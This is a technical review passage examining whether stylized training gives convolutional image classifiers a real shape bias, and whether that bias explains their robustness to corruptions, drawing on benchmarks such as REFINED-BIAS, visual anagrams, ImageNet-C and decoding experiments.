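Kim and colleagues' alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows a network pure shape and pure texture in separate pictures. It uses ten categories people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each category has 300 pictures.

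Kim and colleagues make a shape picture by isolating the object, blurring its surface and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. They make a texture picture by cutting patches of several sizes from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearranging them. People found both kinds much easier than the cue-conflict images. In a survey of 66 people, accuracy was 99% for shape and 87% for texture, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. Another 22 people judged the cue-conflict images.

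The scoring also differs from the older test. Kim and colleagues rank all the categories a network can choose from and take the reciprocal of the correct category's rank, so first place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. A network's shape sensitivity is the average over all $N$ shape pictures:

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct category for picture $i$. If "hourglass" comes first, second and hundredth for three pictures of hourglasses, the average is 0.50. Texture sensitivity works in the same way for the texture pictures. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, and texture preference is the remainder.

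Ranking all the labels avoids the distortion caused by considering only a few. If a network's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and an analysis allows only "cat" and "dog", the network appears to have recognised a cat. On the cue-conflict images, ordinary ImageNet networks identified the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30% of the time when the analysis allowed only a restricted set of labels. When it allowed any label, the figures fell to 4% and 21%.

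Kim and colleagues report that the ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. The sensitivities they list, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50 rather than 0.49, a trivial difference.

REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can use each cue alone. None of its pictures contains two competing cues, so this near-even split doesn't mean that the network would choose shape half the time in a conflict. The shape and texture pictures also come from different categories, and the balance depends on how difficult each set is. Easier textures would have produced a higher texture preference. The ability to use shape alone is closer to what "recognises shapes" ordinarily means, but testing it doesn't replace a measure of preference.

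### Stylized training on REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues tested 32 versions of ResNet-50, including a group trained with style transfer to explicitly promote shape. This group showed a significantly higher shape preference than the ordinary network on their own test, REFINED-BIAS (p = 0.018), but not on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.181). They take this as evidence that REFINED-BIAS reflects the effects of training more faithfully.

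The group contains only three networks: the jointly trained network, Shape-ResNet, and the network from *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*. These are not three independent cases, because Shape-ResNet started from the jointly trained network's weights. The group does not include the network trained on SIN alone, which has a shape bias of 81%.

The table compares these three with the ordinary network and two others from the study. The "mixed pictures" network was trained for 800 epochs with heavy augmentation, including blends of different photographs. Of the adversarially trained networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the table includes the one with the largest permitted pixel changes, measured by total squared size. The shape preferences on REFINED-BIAS are calculated from the published sensitivities.

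| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference, REFINED-BIAS (%) | Shape bias, cue-conflict images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50 | 22 |
| ImageNet and SIN together | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59 | 37 |
| Shape-ResNet | 0.68 | 0.54 | 56 | 23 |
| Debiased | 0.68 | 0.55 | 56 | 31 |
| Mixed pictures | 0.85 | 0.68 | 56 | 20 |
| Adversarial | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46 | 74 |

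The difference in p-values is weak evidence about which test is better. The average rise across the three style-transfer networks is slightly larger on the cue-conflict images, at 8 percentage points compared with 7. The three networks differ too much on those images for the rise to be statistically significant, mainly because Shape-ResNet's score hardly rises. Fine-tuning on photographs had restored this network's preference for texture, as Gavrikov and Keuper also found, so its low score isn't a fault in the older test.

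The sensitivities are more informative. Shape-ResNet has almost the same cue-conflict score as the ordinary network, but its shape sensitivity is higher, 0.68 compared with 0.56. It seems to have kept an improved ability to recognise contours, even though it again favours texture when the two conflict. Its longer training may also have contributed to the higher sensitivity.

The jointly trained network improved more on shape and lost some sensitivity to texture. Both changes raise a shape-bias score, so the network's higher score on the cue-conflict test reflects a mix of the two.

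The last two rows show that a higher shape-bias score need not mean better shape recognition. The network trained with mixed pictures is the best of the six at recognising both shape and texture, yet it has the lowest shape bias. The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias but is the worst at recognising contours. Its score rose even though its shape sensitivity fell, because the cue-conflict test records only which cue determines the network's answer.

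REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues judge it partly by whether its results match what they expect of each training method. For instance, they expect adversarial training to favour neither cue, which is open to question because Chen and colleagues found that this training improved recognition of silhouettes. The result for style-transfer training also depends on the categories, and the effect disappeared (p = 0.919) when Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on categories without a distinctive shape or texture.

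White contours on black also resemble edge maps, which networks trained on photographs and SIN recognise better than ordinary networks do. Each picture contains both an object's outline and its small parts, so a network could score higher on shape sensitivity by recognising a part, such as the hands of a clock, without representing any better how the whole object fits together.

### Silhouettes with rearranged parts

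Stylized images have the same ambiguity. Kim and colleagues compared the categories that networks recognised by shape in cue-conflict images with those they recognised in edge maps and in silhouettes. The categories matched those from edge maps, which show local contours, much better than those from silhouettes, which show the overall outline. Testing for global shape requires pictures that keep the parts but change their arrangement.

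In 2018, Baker and colleagues scrambled the parts of silhouettes that networks had already classified correctly. The networks still gave the same labels, so the researchers concluded that they could encode local edges and the relations between nearby ones, but did not appear to represent global shape. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the group, notes that the networks had also failed to classify outline drawings. The 2018 experiments tested only ordinary networks, not SIN-trained ones.

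Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, used a subtler rearrangement. They split animal silhouettes across the middle and mirrored one half, so a bear's upper body might face left while its legs face right. In "fragmented" silhouettes, the halves no longer line up. In "Frankenstein" silhouettes, they shifted the halves until the outlines met again. This keeps almost all of the contour and changes only how the halves relate to each other.

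Human accuracy fell sharply for both kinds. The networks did about as well on Frankenstein silhouettes as on intact ones, according to *MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for neural networks that includes these pictures. It says that networks rely on local features even after training that gives them a shape bias, and that attempts to train them towards global form failed. This suggests that a network's shape-bias score can rise without any change in its use of global shape, but this general description doesn't measure how a SIN-trained network compares with an ordinary one.

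Doshi and colleagues point out that mirroring half of a silhouette changes little if the animal is nearly symmetrical. Silhouettes also lack the inner contours that Geirhos and colleagues count as part of shape, so a network could fail this test and still use the arrangement of eyes, mouth and ears.

### Photographs with scrambled structure

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested SIN-trained networks on pictures that keep these inner details. They took 2,400 ImageNet photographs and made two scrambled versions of each with Gatys and colleagues' texture-synthesis method. These versions match the original's Gram matrices, so they contain similar local patterns, but the overall arrangement is different. The task is to pick the odd one out of the three.

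The researchers used each network's final-layer features for the three pictures, rather than its category predictions, and chose the picture whose features differed most, on average, from those of the other two. They measured the difference by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of features are proportional and grows as their patterns diverge. If the scrambled versions are 0.2 apart and each is 0.4 from the original, the original's average distance is 0.4 and each scrambled version's is 0.3, so the method correctly picks the original. A network succeeds when the scrambled versions resemble each other more than either resembles the original.

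Random guessing would score about 33%. Thirty-two people averaged 85.5% after seeing the three pictures together for 800 milliseconds. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 69.4%, and the SIN-trained one scored 52.6%. On this measure, the network with the much higher shape bias is less sensitive to global structure.

Wen and colleagues also trained their own ResNet-50s on photographs plus 100 altered pictures per category. One set of added pictures was stylized. Another was scrambled, and the network had to put those pictures in a separate "scrambled" category. The last column gives accuracy on stylized versions of ImageNet photographs.

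| Training | Odd-one-out accuracy (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Stylized images top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 76.1 | 26.1 |
| With stylized pictures | 73.3 | 78.1 | 52.2 |
| With scrambled pictures | 98.6 | 77.7 | 24.9 |
| With both | 98.7 | 77.8 | 52.2 |

Adding stylized pictures to the training data doubled accuracy on stylized images but raised the odd-one-out score by only 4 points. Some of that rise may come from differences in how the networks were trained, because the ordinary network used weights released with PyTorch, while Wen and colleagues trained the others themselves. Learning to detect scrambled pictures did not improve accuracy on stylized ones. Tolerating changes of style and noticing changes of structure seem to be largely separate abilities, and a network can learn both.

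They then mapped the pixels to which each network was most sensitive, averaging over several noisy copies of each picture. For an owl, the map was concentrated around an eye for the network trained with stylized pictures, but covered much of the bird for the one trained with scrambled pictures. Wen and colleagues suggest that stylized training teaches a network to detect eyes because they stay recognisable in any painting style. The maps come from a handful of examples, and they show where small pixel changes affect a network's answer, but not whether it ignores the rest of the picture.

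The odd-one-out test doesn't directly measure shape recognition. A network might pick the odd one out by detecting distortions left by the texture-synthesis program, or by detecting a changed layout without identifying the object. A vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without category labels, scored 93.7%, well above people. The SIN-trained network may also be at a disadvantage because its training after the starting weights included no photographs. Its low score is therefore stronger evidence that its sensitivity to global shape didn't improve than that it declined.

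### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues devised a test that requires a network both to use global structure and to recognise objects. The test consists of visual anagrams, which are pictures that show something else when their pieces are rearranged. Each one is a 4 by 4 grid of square pieces that might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

The anagrams were generated with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. At each step, the model predicts what noise to remove to make the current picture look more like a wolf. The program then rearranges the pieces, and the model predicts what to remove to make the new arrangement look more like an elephant. After moving the pieces back, the program combines both predictions and updates the picture, so that the same pieces can form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

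The test has 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both pictures, and its Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs it gets right. Random guessing would get one pair in 81 right, or 1.2%. A network that only counted local features inside the pieces would give the same answer for both arrangements and get every pair wrong. It also couldn't raise its score just by becoming less sensitive to texture.

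New edges form where pieces meet, and a network might use these without processing the whole animal. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, which can use such edges but can't relate distant pieces. The three versions scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so local edges at the joins are not enough.

The ordinary ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one of the same size trained to match pictures with text scored 77.8%. The two transformers had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. Networks can therefore differ greatly in how much they use global structure, and the best ones approach the human score.

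Stylized training greatly increased shape bias, but networks with and without it had similar anagram scores. Adversarial training and Top-K, which keeps only the strongest responses, gave the same pattern. Across all 86 networks, those with more shape bias tended to have higher anagram scores (a moderate correlation, r = 0.64). But the experiments that changed a network's training or activations suggest that raising shape bias doesn't by itself improve the use of global shape.

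A network might also score low on this test because it is unfamiliar with pictures that look like simple black paintings on grey, even if it can use the arrangement of parts in photographs. Scoring in pairs lowers the results too, since a network that identified each picture independently with 41% accuracy would get both pictures right in about 17% of pairs. However, unfamiliar painting styles should affect a network trained on stylized images less than an ordinary one, so its lack of improvement is stronger evidence that this training did not teach it to use the arrangement of parts.

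The best-supported benefit of stylized training is that networks get better at recognising objects from their contours when the usual texture is missing or unfamiliar. Networks could get all of this benefit from local shape, and neither the odd-one-out test nor the anagram test shows a clear gain in the use of global shape.

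## Is shape bias what makes the retrained network more robust?

The SIN-trained ResNet-50 is more robust than the ImageNet-trained one to many kinds of image corruption, and Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to its shape bias. They reason that noise, rain and snow easily disrupt an object's texture but leave its shape fairly intact. Later experiments confirm that stylized training improves robustness, but they suggest that shape bias is an unlikely cause. Other kinds of training raise shape bias considerably without making networks more robust, and training on varied styles improves robustness even in networks that still rely mostly on texture.

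### Noise, contrast and blur

Geirhos and colleagues tested both networks on increasingly distorted photographs. They added random noise and lowered the contrast. They also applied a high-pass filter, which removes gradual changes in brightness and leaves fine edges, and a low-pass filter, which blurs the picture by removing fine detail. Other tests used phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture relative to one another, and eidolon perturbations, which jumble the picture's local structure.

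The SIN-trained network was a few percentage points less accurate on undistorted images but more accurate under almost every distortion, often close to human accuracy. It had not been trained on any of these distortions. Earlier work had found that training a network on one distortion generally doesn't make it robust to others, so such a broad improvement suggested a change in how the network recognises objects.

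Blur was the exception. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the extra fine detail in SIN and a reliance on sharp edges may be the cause. Gavrikov and Keuper found the same weakness when they kept only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of spatial frequencies in ImageNet images. To allow for differences in ordinary accuracy, they divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on the originals. The ratio averaged 0.63 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the SIN-trained one.

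Shape bias does not easily explain this exception. Blur removes fine texture but leaves an object's overall outline, so a network that relied on global shape should tolerate blur well.

### Results on ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five levels of severity. Some kinds are harder than others, so the standard score compares a network's errors with AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of pictures a network gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

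$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

If a network gets 60% of foggy pictures wrong and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the network's score for fog is 75. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 scores.

Dan Hendrycks, who co-created the benchmark, supplied the results for all four versions of ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues compared. Lower scores are better, and the first row repeats each network's shape bias.

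| | ImageNet-trained | SIN-trained | Jointly trained | Shape-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias (%) | 21 | 81 | 33 | 20 |
| **Mean corruption error** | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 73.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| Shot noise | 81.6 | 73.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Impulse noise | 82.6 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 77.5 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| Glass blur | 88.6 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 86.0 |
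| Motion blur | 78.0 | 79.7 | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Snow | 77.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Frost | 74.8 | 74.4 | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| Contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8 | 81.1 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Pixelation | 76.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 75.0 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 73.2 |

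Joint training lowers the mean error from 76.7 to 69.3 and improves the scores for 13 of the 15 corruptions. The SIN-trained network, by far the most shape-biased, has the highest mean error of the four networks.

That ranking is partly unfair to the SIN-trained network. It is 16 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on undamaged pictures, and corruption error also counts the mistakes it would have made without the damage. Brightening, for example, does little harm, and Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 still recognised 91% of the pictures in their test after brightening. Most of the SIN-trained network's extra errors on brightened pictures would therefore probably have occurred without the brightening. Despite its lower accuracy on undamaged pictures, it does better than the ordinary network under all three kinds of noise. The accuracy gap on undamaged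 pictures was much smaller in the earlier distortion tests, which used 16 broad categories, and this helps explain why the same network looked so robust there.

The other two networks fit the shape explanation less well. The jointly trained network is the most robust, although it still mostly follows texture. Shape-ResNet keeps about 40% of the improvement from joint training but has no more shape bias than an ordinary network, so a preference for shape can't account for the improvement it keeps. Its better recognition of contours or its longer training might explain it.

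### Shape or variety

According to Geirhos and colleagues, stylized training makes the network rely on shape, which remains recognizable when an image is damaged. Mummadi and colleagues propose instead that stylization varies the appearance of each category, which makes the network less sensitive to changes in appearance generally, including noise and frost. In their account, the training also raises shape bias, but this does not improve robustness.

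Stylized training should raise shape bias and robustness together, whether the robustness comes from shape bias or from the varied appearance of the training images. Training that raises shape bias without varying the style can distinguish the two explanations. The network should become more robust if shape bias is the cause, but remain about as fragile as before if varied appearance is.

### Training on edge maps

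Mummadi and colleagues ran this test with edge maps. They used 20 ImageNet categories, with 25,784 training and 1,000 validation images. A neural edge detector traced the contours in each training image, and a threshold turned the result into pure black and white. The resulting edge maps all have a similar style.

Several ResNet-18s were each trained on a different kind of altered picture for 75 epochs, then on those pictures and the original photographs together for another 75. The second stage brought every network to about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in their accuracy on damaged pictures can't come from differences in ordinary accuracy. Such differences had complicated the comparison of the SIN-trained ResNet-50 with the others.

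To push the networks further from texture, they added style randomization, which resembles AdaIN but replaces each channel's mean and standard deviation with random numbers instead of a painting's values. They applied it only when the network was processing ordinary photographs.

Besides edge maps and stylized photographs, they tried several combinations. They stylized the edge maps with paintings. They trained one network on edge maps first and stylized photographs later. They trained another on equal blends of each stylized edge map and its original photograph, which restored some natural texture.

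The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images and the shape bias calculated from those counts. The last column is plain accuracy averaged over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and five severities.

| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on damaged pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
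| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75%, but the average error on damaged pictures rose slightly, from 35.3% to 38.0%. Adding painting styles to the edge maps cut that error to 28.2%. The network trained on the blended pictures was the most robust, with an error of 21.0%, although it gave fewer shape answers than any other network trained on altered pictures. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that style variation produces the robustness and that increased shape bias is only a by-product.

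They also describe the edge-trained network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs. It gave more shape answers, 46 compared with 34, but did not score higher on the usual ratio, because the stylized network gave almost no texture answers. A shuffling test supports their description. When they cut pictures into a 4 by 4 grid and rearranged the squares, the edge-trained network still recognised 28% of the pictures and the stylized one 36%, so the edge-trained network seems to depend more on the arrangement of parts. The case against shape bias as the cause of robustness doesn't depend on which network is more shape-biased, because edge training raised shape bias far above the ordinary level by both count and ratio without improving robustness.

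In larger networks too, giving more shape answers did not always come with higher accuracy on damaged pictures. Training a ResNet-50 on edge maps raised its shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 65 to 164, but lowered its accuracy on damaged pictures from 58.0% to 52.2%. Training on stylized photographs gave 141 shape answers and 78.2% accuracy. In a test with 200 ImageNet categories instead of 20, a ResNet-18 trained on edge maps and then stylized photographs gave 337 shape answers out of 880, compared with 273 for one trained on stylized photographs alone. Its accuracy on damaged pictures was lower, at 47.7% compared with 52.4%.

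### Possible objections to the edge-map test

Besides differing from photographs in texture, edge maps have no colour or shading, and their backgrounds are mostly blank. A network might learn contour detectors from them that work poorly on photographs, in which case the test would be weak evidence about shape. However, the edge-trained networks also used contours more in other kinds of picture, giving many more shape answers on cue-conflict images, which have colour and shading.

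Mummadi and colleagues answered this objection more directly with another experiment. They trained a DenseNet-121, a different convolutional architecture, first on edge maps and then only on photographs, so its final training included no line drawings. It gave 164 shape answers out of 400, compared with 55 for a network trained only on photographs. Yet the two were almost equally accurate on damaged pictures, at 62.4% and 62.7%. MobileNetV2, a compact network, behaved similarly, with 148 shape answers compared with 90 and accuracies of 56.6% and 56.5%.

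Perhaps shape bias does help, but edge training also does some unrelated harm that cancels the benefit. The drop in ResNet-50's accuracy suggests that edge training can do harm. But the benefit and the harm would have to cancel almost exactly in both DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, which seems unlikely.

A stronger objection is that edge maps teach a network to rely on thin, sharp contours. Noise can create false edges and blur can erase real ones, so a network that relied on an object's coarse overall form might be more robust. The edge-map experiments don't rule this out, but it doesn't help explain the robustness of SIN-trained networks. Tests with rearranged parts give no clear sign that stylized training improves the use of global form, and the SIN-trained network's weakness under blur suggests that it also relies on fine contours.

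Variety doesn't fully explain the robustness either. Style randomization also varies appearance, though inside the network, and it did not make the edge-trained ResNet-18 more robust, so the kind of variety must matter. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that training images should vary widely in appearance while staying close to natural photographs. They proposed this after seeing their results, but their blending experiment supports it. Robustness was highest when the blend balanced the stylized edge map and the photograph, and fell when either dominated.

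Stylizing photographs with other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings was nearly as effective. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* also takes textures from other photographs. Its method lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error about as much as joint training on SIN did, but the network still classified images mostly by texture.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training offers another test because it raises shape bias without changing the style of the pictures. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, it made AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 classify images mostly by shape. If shape bias makes networks more robust, all three should have improved in robustness.

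They compared the standard and adversarially trained versions on ImageNet-C, again using only pictures that both had classified correctly before corruption, so differences in accuracy on uncorrupted pictures don't affect the results. The table shows the average accuracy over all 15 corruptions, then the accuracy on five of them individually. "Adv." marks the adversarially trained networks.

| Accuracy (%) | AlexNet | AlexNet, adv. | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, adv. | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adv. |
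|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 35.1 | 44.9 | 58.3 | 38.8 | 56.9 | 48.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.8 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 26.6 | 45.7 | 33.6 |
| Glass blur | 22.5 | 42.9 | 22.4 | 42.8 | 24.9 | 50.9 |
| Fog | 27.7 | 1.6 | 65.2 | 12.0 | 64.5 | 3.7 |
| Low contrast | 18.1 | 1.9 | 79.0 | 22.3 | 61.5 | 3.4 |
| Pixelation | 57.7 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 71.1 | 83.8 |

Shape bias alone can't explain the changes in robustness. The share of shape answers rose by about 40 to 50 percentage points in all three architectures, but robustness rose by 10 points in AlexNet and fell by 8 in ResNet-50 and by almost 20 in GoogLeNet.

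Most of AlexNet's gain is on the three kinds of noise. Chen and colleagues attribute its tolerance of noise to its smoother filters, but GoogLeNet's accuracy under Gaussian noise halved even though its filters also became smoother. The effects of adversarial training evidently depend on the architecture in ways that neither shape bias nor smooth filters predict.

ResNet-50's drop in accuracy after adversarial training comes almost entirely from fog and low contrast. Over the other 13 corruptions, the standard and adversarially trained versions average about 56% and 55% accuracy. Fog and low contrast leave contours in place but make them faint. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixels, and the network may also learn to ignore faint contours.

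The SIN-trained ResNet-50 has a similar shape bias, but reducing contrast hurts it less than it hurts the ordinary network, with a corruption error of 63.6 compared with 71.4. Two networks that strongly prefer shape can therefore respond to the same corruption in opposite ways, depending on how they acquired that preference.

### Comparisons across many networks

A few networks might be exceptions to a general rule, so Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a correlation between shape bias and robustness across 48 versions of ResNet-50. They kept the architecture fixed because it affects both, and so could make them correlate even if neither causes the other. They measured robustness as average accuracy on ImageNet-C, on a companion set with ten more corruptions, and on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that other classifiers get wrong.

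Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias was not significantly correlated with robustness. It was moderately correlated only with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other renditions, which lack the usual textures. Part of that correlation may come from the training data, since some of the networks had trained on SIN and one of the three test sets of renditions consisted of stylized images.

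In the adversarially trained networks, shape bias tended to rise as the permitted pixel changes grew, while accuracy on ImageNet-C first improved slightly and then fell. Accuracy was 40.9% in a network trained by the same program without any pixel changes, about 42% with small changes and 30.7% with the largest changes of one type. Whether shape bias appears to help or hurt robustness therefore depends on which of these networks are compared.

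Robustness can also improve without any rise in shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on an additional 100 million photographs. It generally performed better than the ordinary version but had the same shape bias, 21%.

A network's ability to recognise pictures that contain only fine detail predicted its robustness better than shape bias did. Robustness was positively correlated with this ability, but levelled off or fell once networks had a little of it. This is surprising because most ImageNet-C corruptions disturb fine detail. It also counts against the idea that networks become robust by using only large contours and no texture. Even the best network recognised just 9% of the fine-detail pictures on average, so it can't rely mainly on fine detail.

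Other comparisons are more favourable to shape. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) measures accuracy on pictures with smoothed surfaces and on pictures cut into irregular pieces and shuffled. It combines the two accuracies into a new shape-bias score and also uses the altered pictures to estimate robustness. Across a range of ImageNet networks, estimated robustness tended to rise with both the new score and the cue-conflict score. This is weak evidence that shape bias protects against noise or fog, because the new score and the robustness estimate come from the same altered pictures.

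Training that varies shapes directly can also improve robustness. *Shift from texture bias to shape bias* (2023) describes a method that deforms the edges in training pictures and generates new pictures from the deformed edges, so that the network has to learn contours more thoroughly. It reports better robustness to noise than earlier methods. But the generated pictures also add variety to the training set, so the improvement could come from shape bias or from the added variety.

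Using a version of ImageNet with balanced categories, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) found in *Shape-Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that shape isn't always the better cue. Their method adjusts how much different features contribute to each picture's classification instead of always favouring shape. They report better robustness than earlier methods to corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of style. If the useful cue varies from picture to picture, a fixed preference for either shape or texture would make some pictures harder to classify.

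### Where stylized training helps

Stylized training still makes the network more robust to most corruptions, though shape bias is probably not the reason. Joint training on photographs and SIN helps most with pixelation and noise, lowering ResNet-50's corruption error by about 14 to 15 points for each. The error falls by roughly 7 to 10 points for snow, motion blur, JPEG compression, glass blur and elastic distortion, and by 4 to 5 for defocus blur, low contrast and frost. It falls by little more than a point for fog and rises slightly for zoom blur and brightness changes.

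Training on SIN alone beats joint training only on low contrast, so it is a poor substitute unless that is the main concern. Compared with ordinary training, it raises the error by 14 points for defocus blur and 11 points for zoom blur. Including photographs in the training set largely prevents this, and the jointly trained network handles defocus blur better than the ordinary one. Later fine-tuning on photographs alone removes much of the protection against noise, and Shape-ResNet keeps only 4 to 5 points of the gain.

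## Does retraining create shape features or make existing ones count for more?

Training on stylized images might lead a network to follow shape in three ways. The network might learn shape features it lacked before, or give more weight to shape features it already had. Or it might lose texture features, so that shape determines most of its decisions when shape and texture conflict. These changes can occur together.

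Decoding experiments and last-layer retraining help to separate these hypotheses. In a decoding experiment, researchers freeze a trained network and train a linear classifier to predict a picture's shape or texture from the values in one hidden layer. If the classifier succeeds on new pictures, the information is decodable from that layer, whether or not the network uses it. In last-layer retraining, researchers freeze everything below the last layer and train a new last layer on different pictures. The new layer can only combine the existing channels with new weights.

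| Hypothesis | Decoding from the SIN-trained network, compared with the ImageNet-trained one | New last layer on ImageNet-trained features |
|---|---|---|
| New shape features | Shape is easier to decode | Shape bias hardly rises |
| More weight on existing features | Shape and texture are about as easy to decode | Shape bias rises nearly as far as with full training |
| Loss of texture features | Texture is harder to decode | No clear prediction |

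The last cell is open because a new last layer can ignore texture channels that still exist. A better test of texture loss would be the reverse experiment, which is to train a new last layer on photographs using the frozen features of a SIN-trained network. If the texture features were gone, the network would still favour shape.

### Shape in the hidden layers of texture-biased networks

Hermann and colleagues decoded shape and texture from an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on centre crops of ImageNet photographs. They trained linear classifiers to identify either the shape or the texture of about 60% of the cue-conflict images, then tested them on the rest, where chance accuracy was 6.25%. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy at the last convolutional layer, followed by how often each network's own answers matched each cue.

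| Network | Shape decoded (%) | Texture decoded (%) | Own answers matching shape (%) | Own answers matching texture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9 | 65.6 | 19.3 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 15.7 | 44.9 |

Both networks contain far more shape information than their answers reflect. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the linear classifiers were trained on cue-conflict images and chose among only 16 categories, while the networks had been trained on photographs in 1,000 categories. The sizes of the training and test sets also imply that most test images used an object photograph that had appeared in training with a different texture. Even so, the shape accuracy of the ResNet-50 classifier is more than ten times chance.

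Shape information declines near the output. In AlexNet, shape is easier to decode than texture in every convolutional layer, but shape then becomes harder to decode through the fully connected layers, the final layers in which every unit takes input from the whole picture. In ResNet-50, the decline comes after global pooling, which averages each channel over all positions just before the last layer. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. In ResNet-50, some loss is likely whatever the channels detect, because averaging discards the position of every response and cuts the linear classifier's inputs from 100,352 to 2,048.

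Texture also dominates the differences between images in the layers near the output. In another test, the researchers labelled each cue-conflict image by its five nearest neighbours in the next-to-last layer of a different ResNet-50. The label matched the texture for 60.5% of the images and the shape for 4.3%. Unlike a linear classifier, this method can't pick out the channels that are useful for shape, so the many channels that vary with texture outweigh the rest.

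*From photos to sketches* reports a similar decline for drawings. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, photographs and drawings of objects produce highly similar responses in the intermediate layers, but the similarity drops sharply in later layers. A VGG-16 with random weights does not show this drop, so training on photographs seems to cause it.

Networks trained on photographs therefore have shape features, and a SIN-trained network didn't have to start from nothing. But these experiments don't show whether the SIN-trained network's shape features are better than an ordinary network's.

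### Features that training strengthens or suppresses

If texture already predicts the category, a network may not need to learn shape. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied such cases with artificial pictures, controlling how well each feature predicted the label. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the pictures by one of these three features.

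All three features could be decoded from the upper layers of both architectures even with random weights, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. Training a model on one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless accuracy was already perfect. The other two became harder to decode than before training, though accuracy stayed above chance.

When shape and texture predicted the label equally well, the networks mainly learned shape. Texture was much harder to decode, and in AlexNet's last convolutional layer it was even harder to decode than in the untrained network. When colour and shape were equally predictive, the networks similarly favoured colour over shape. A network can therefore suppress a feature that predicts the label perfectly if an easier feature does too.

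A network can favor an easier feature even when it is less reliable. In an experiment with strings of 32 ones and zeros, a small network could use an easy feature that was right 80% of the time or a harder one that was right 90% of the time. It relied mostly on the easy one. The harder feature could be reliably decoded only when the network used it.

By analogy, training on photographs could leave shape features weaker than they could be, because texture also predicts the category. Training on SIN would then strengthen shape features and weaken texture features. However, the networks preferred shape to texture in these artificial pictures, whereas networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture. Part of the reason may be that Hermann and Lampinen didn't crop the pictures, since random cropping favours texture.

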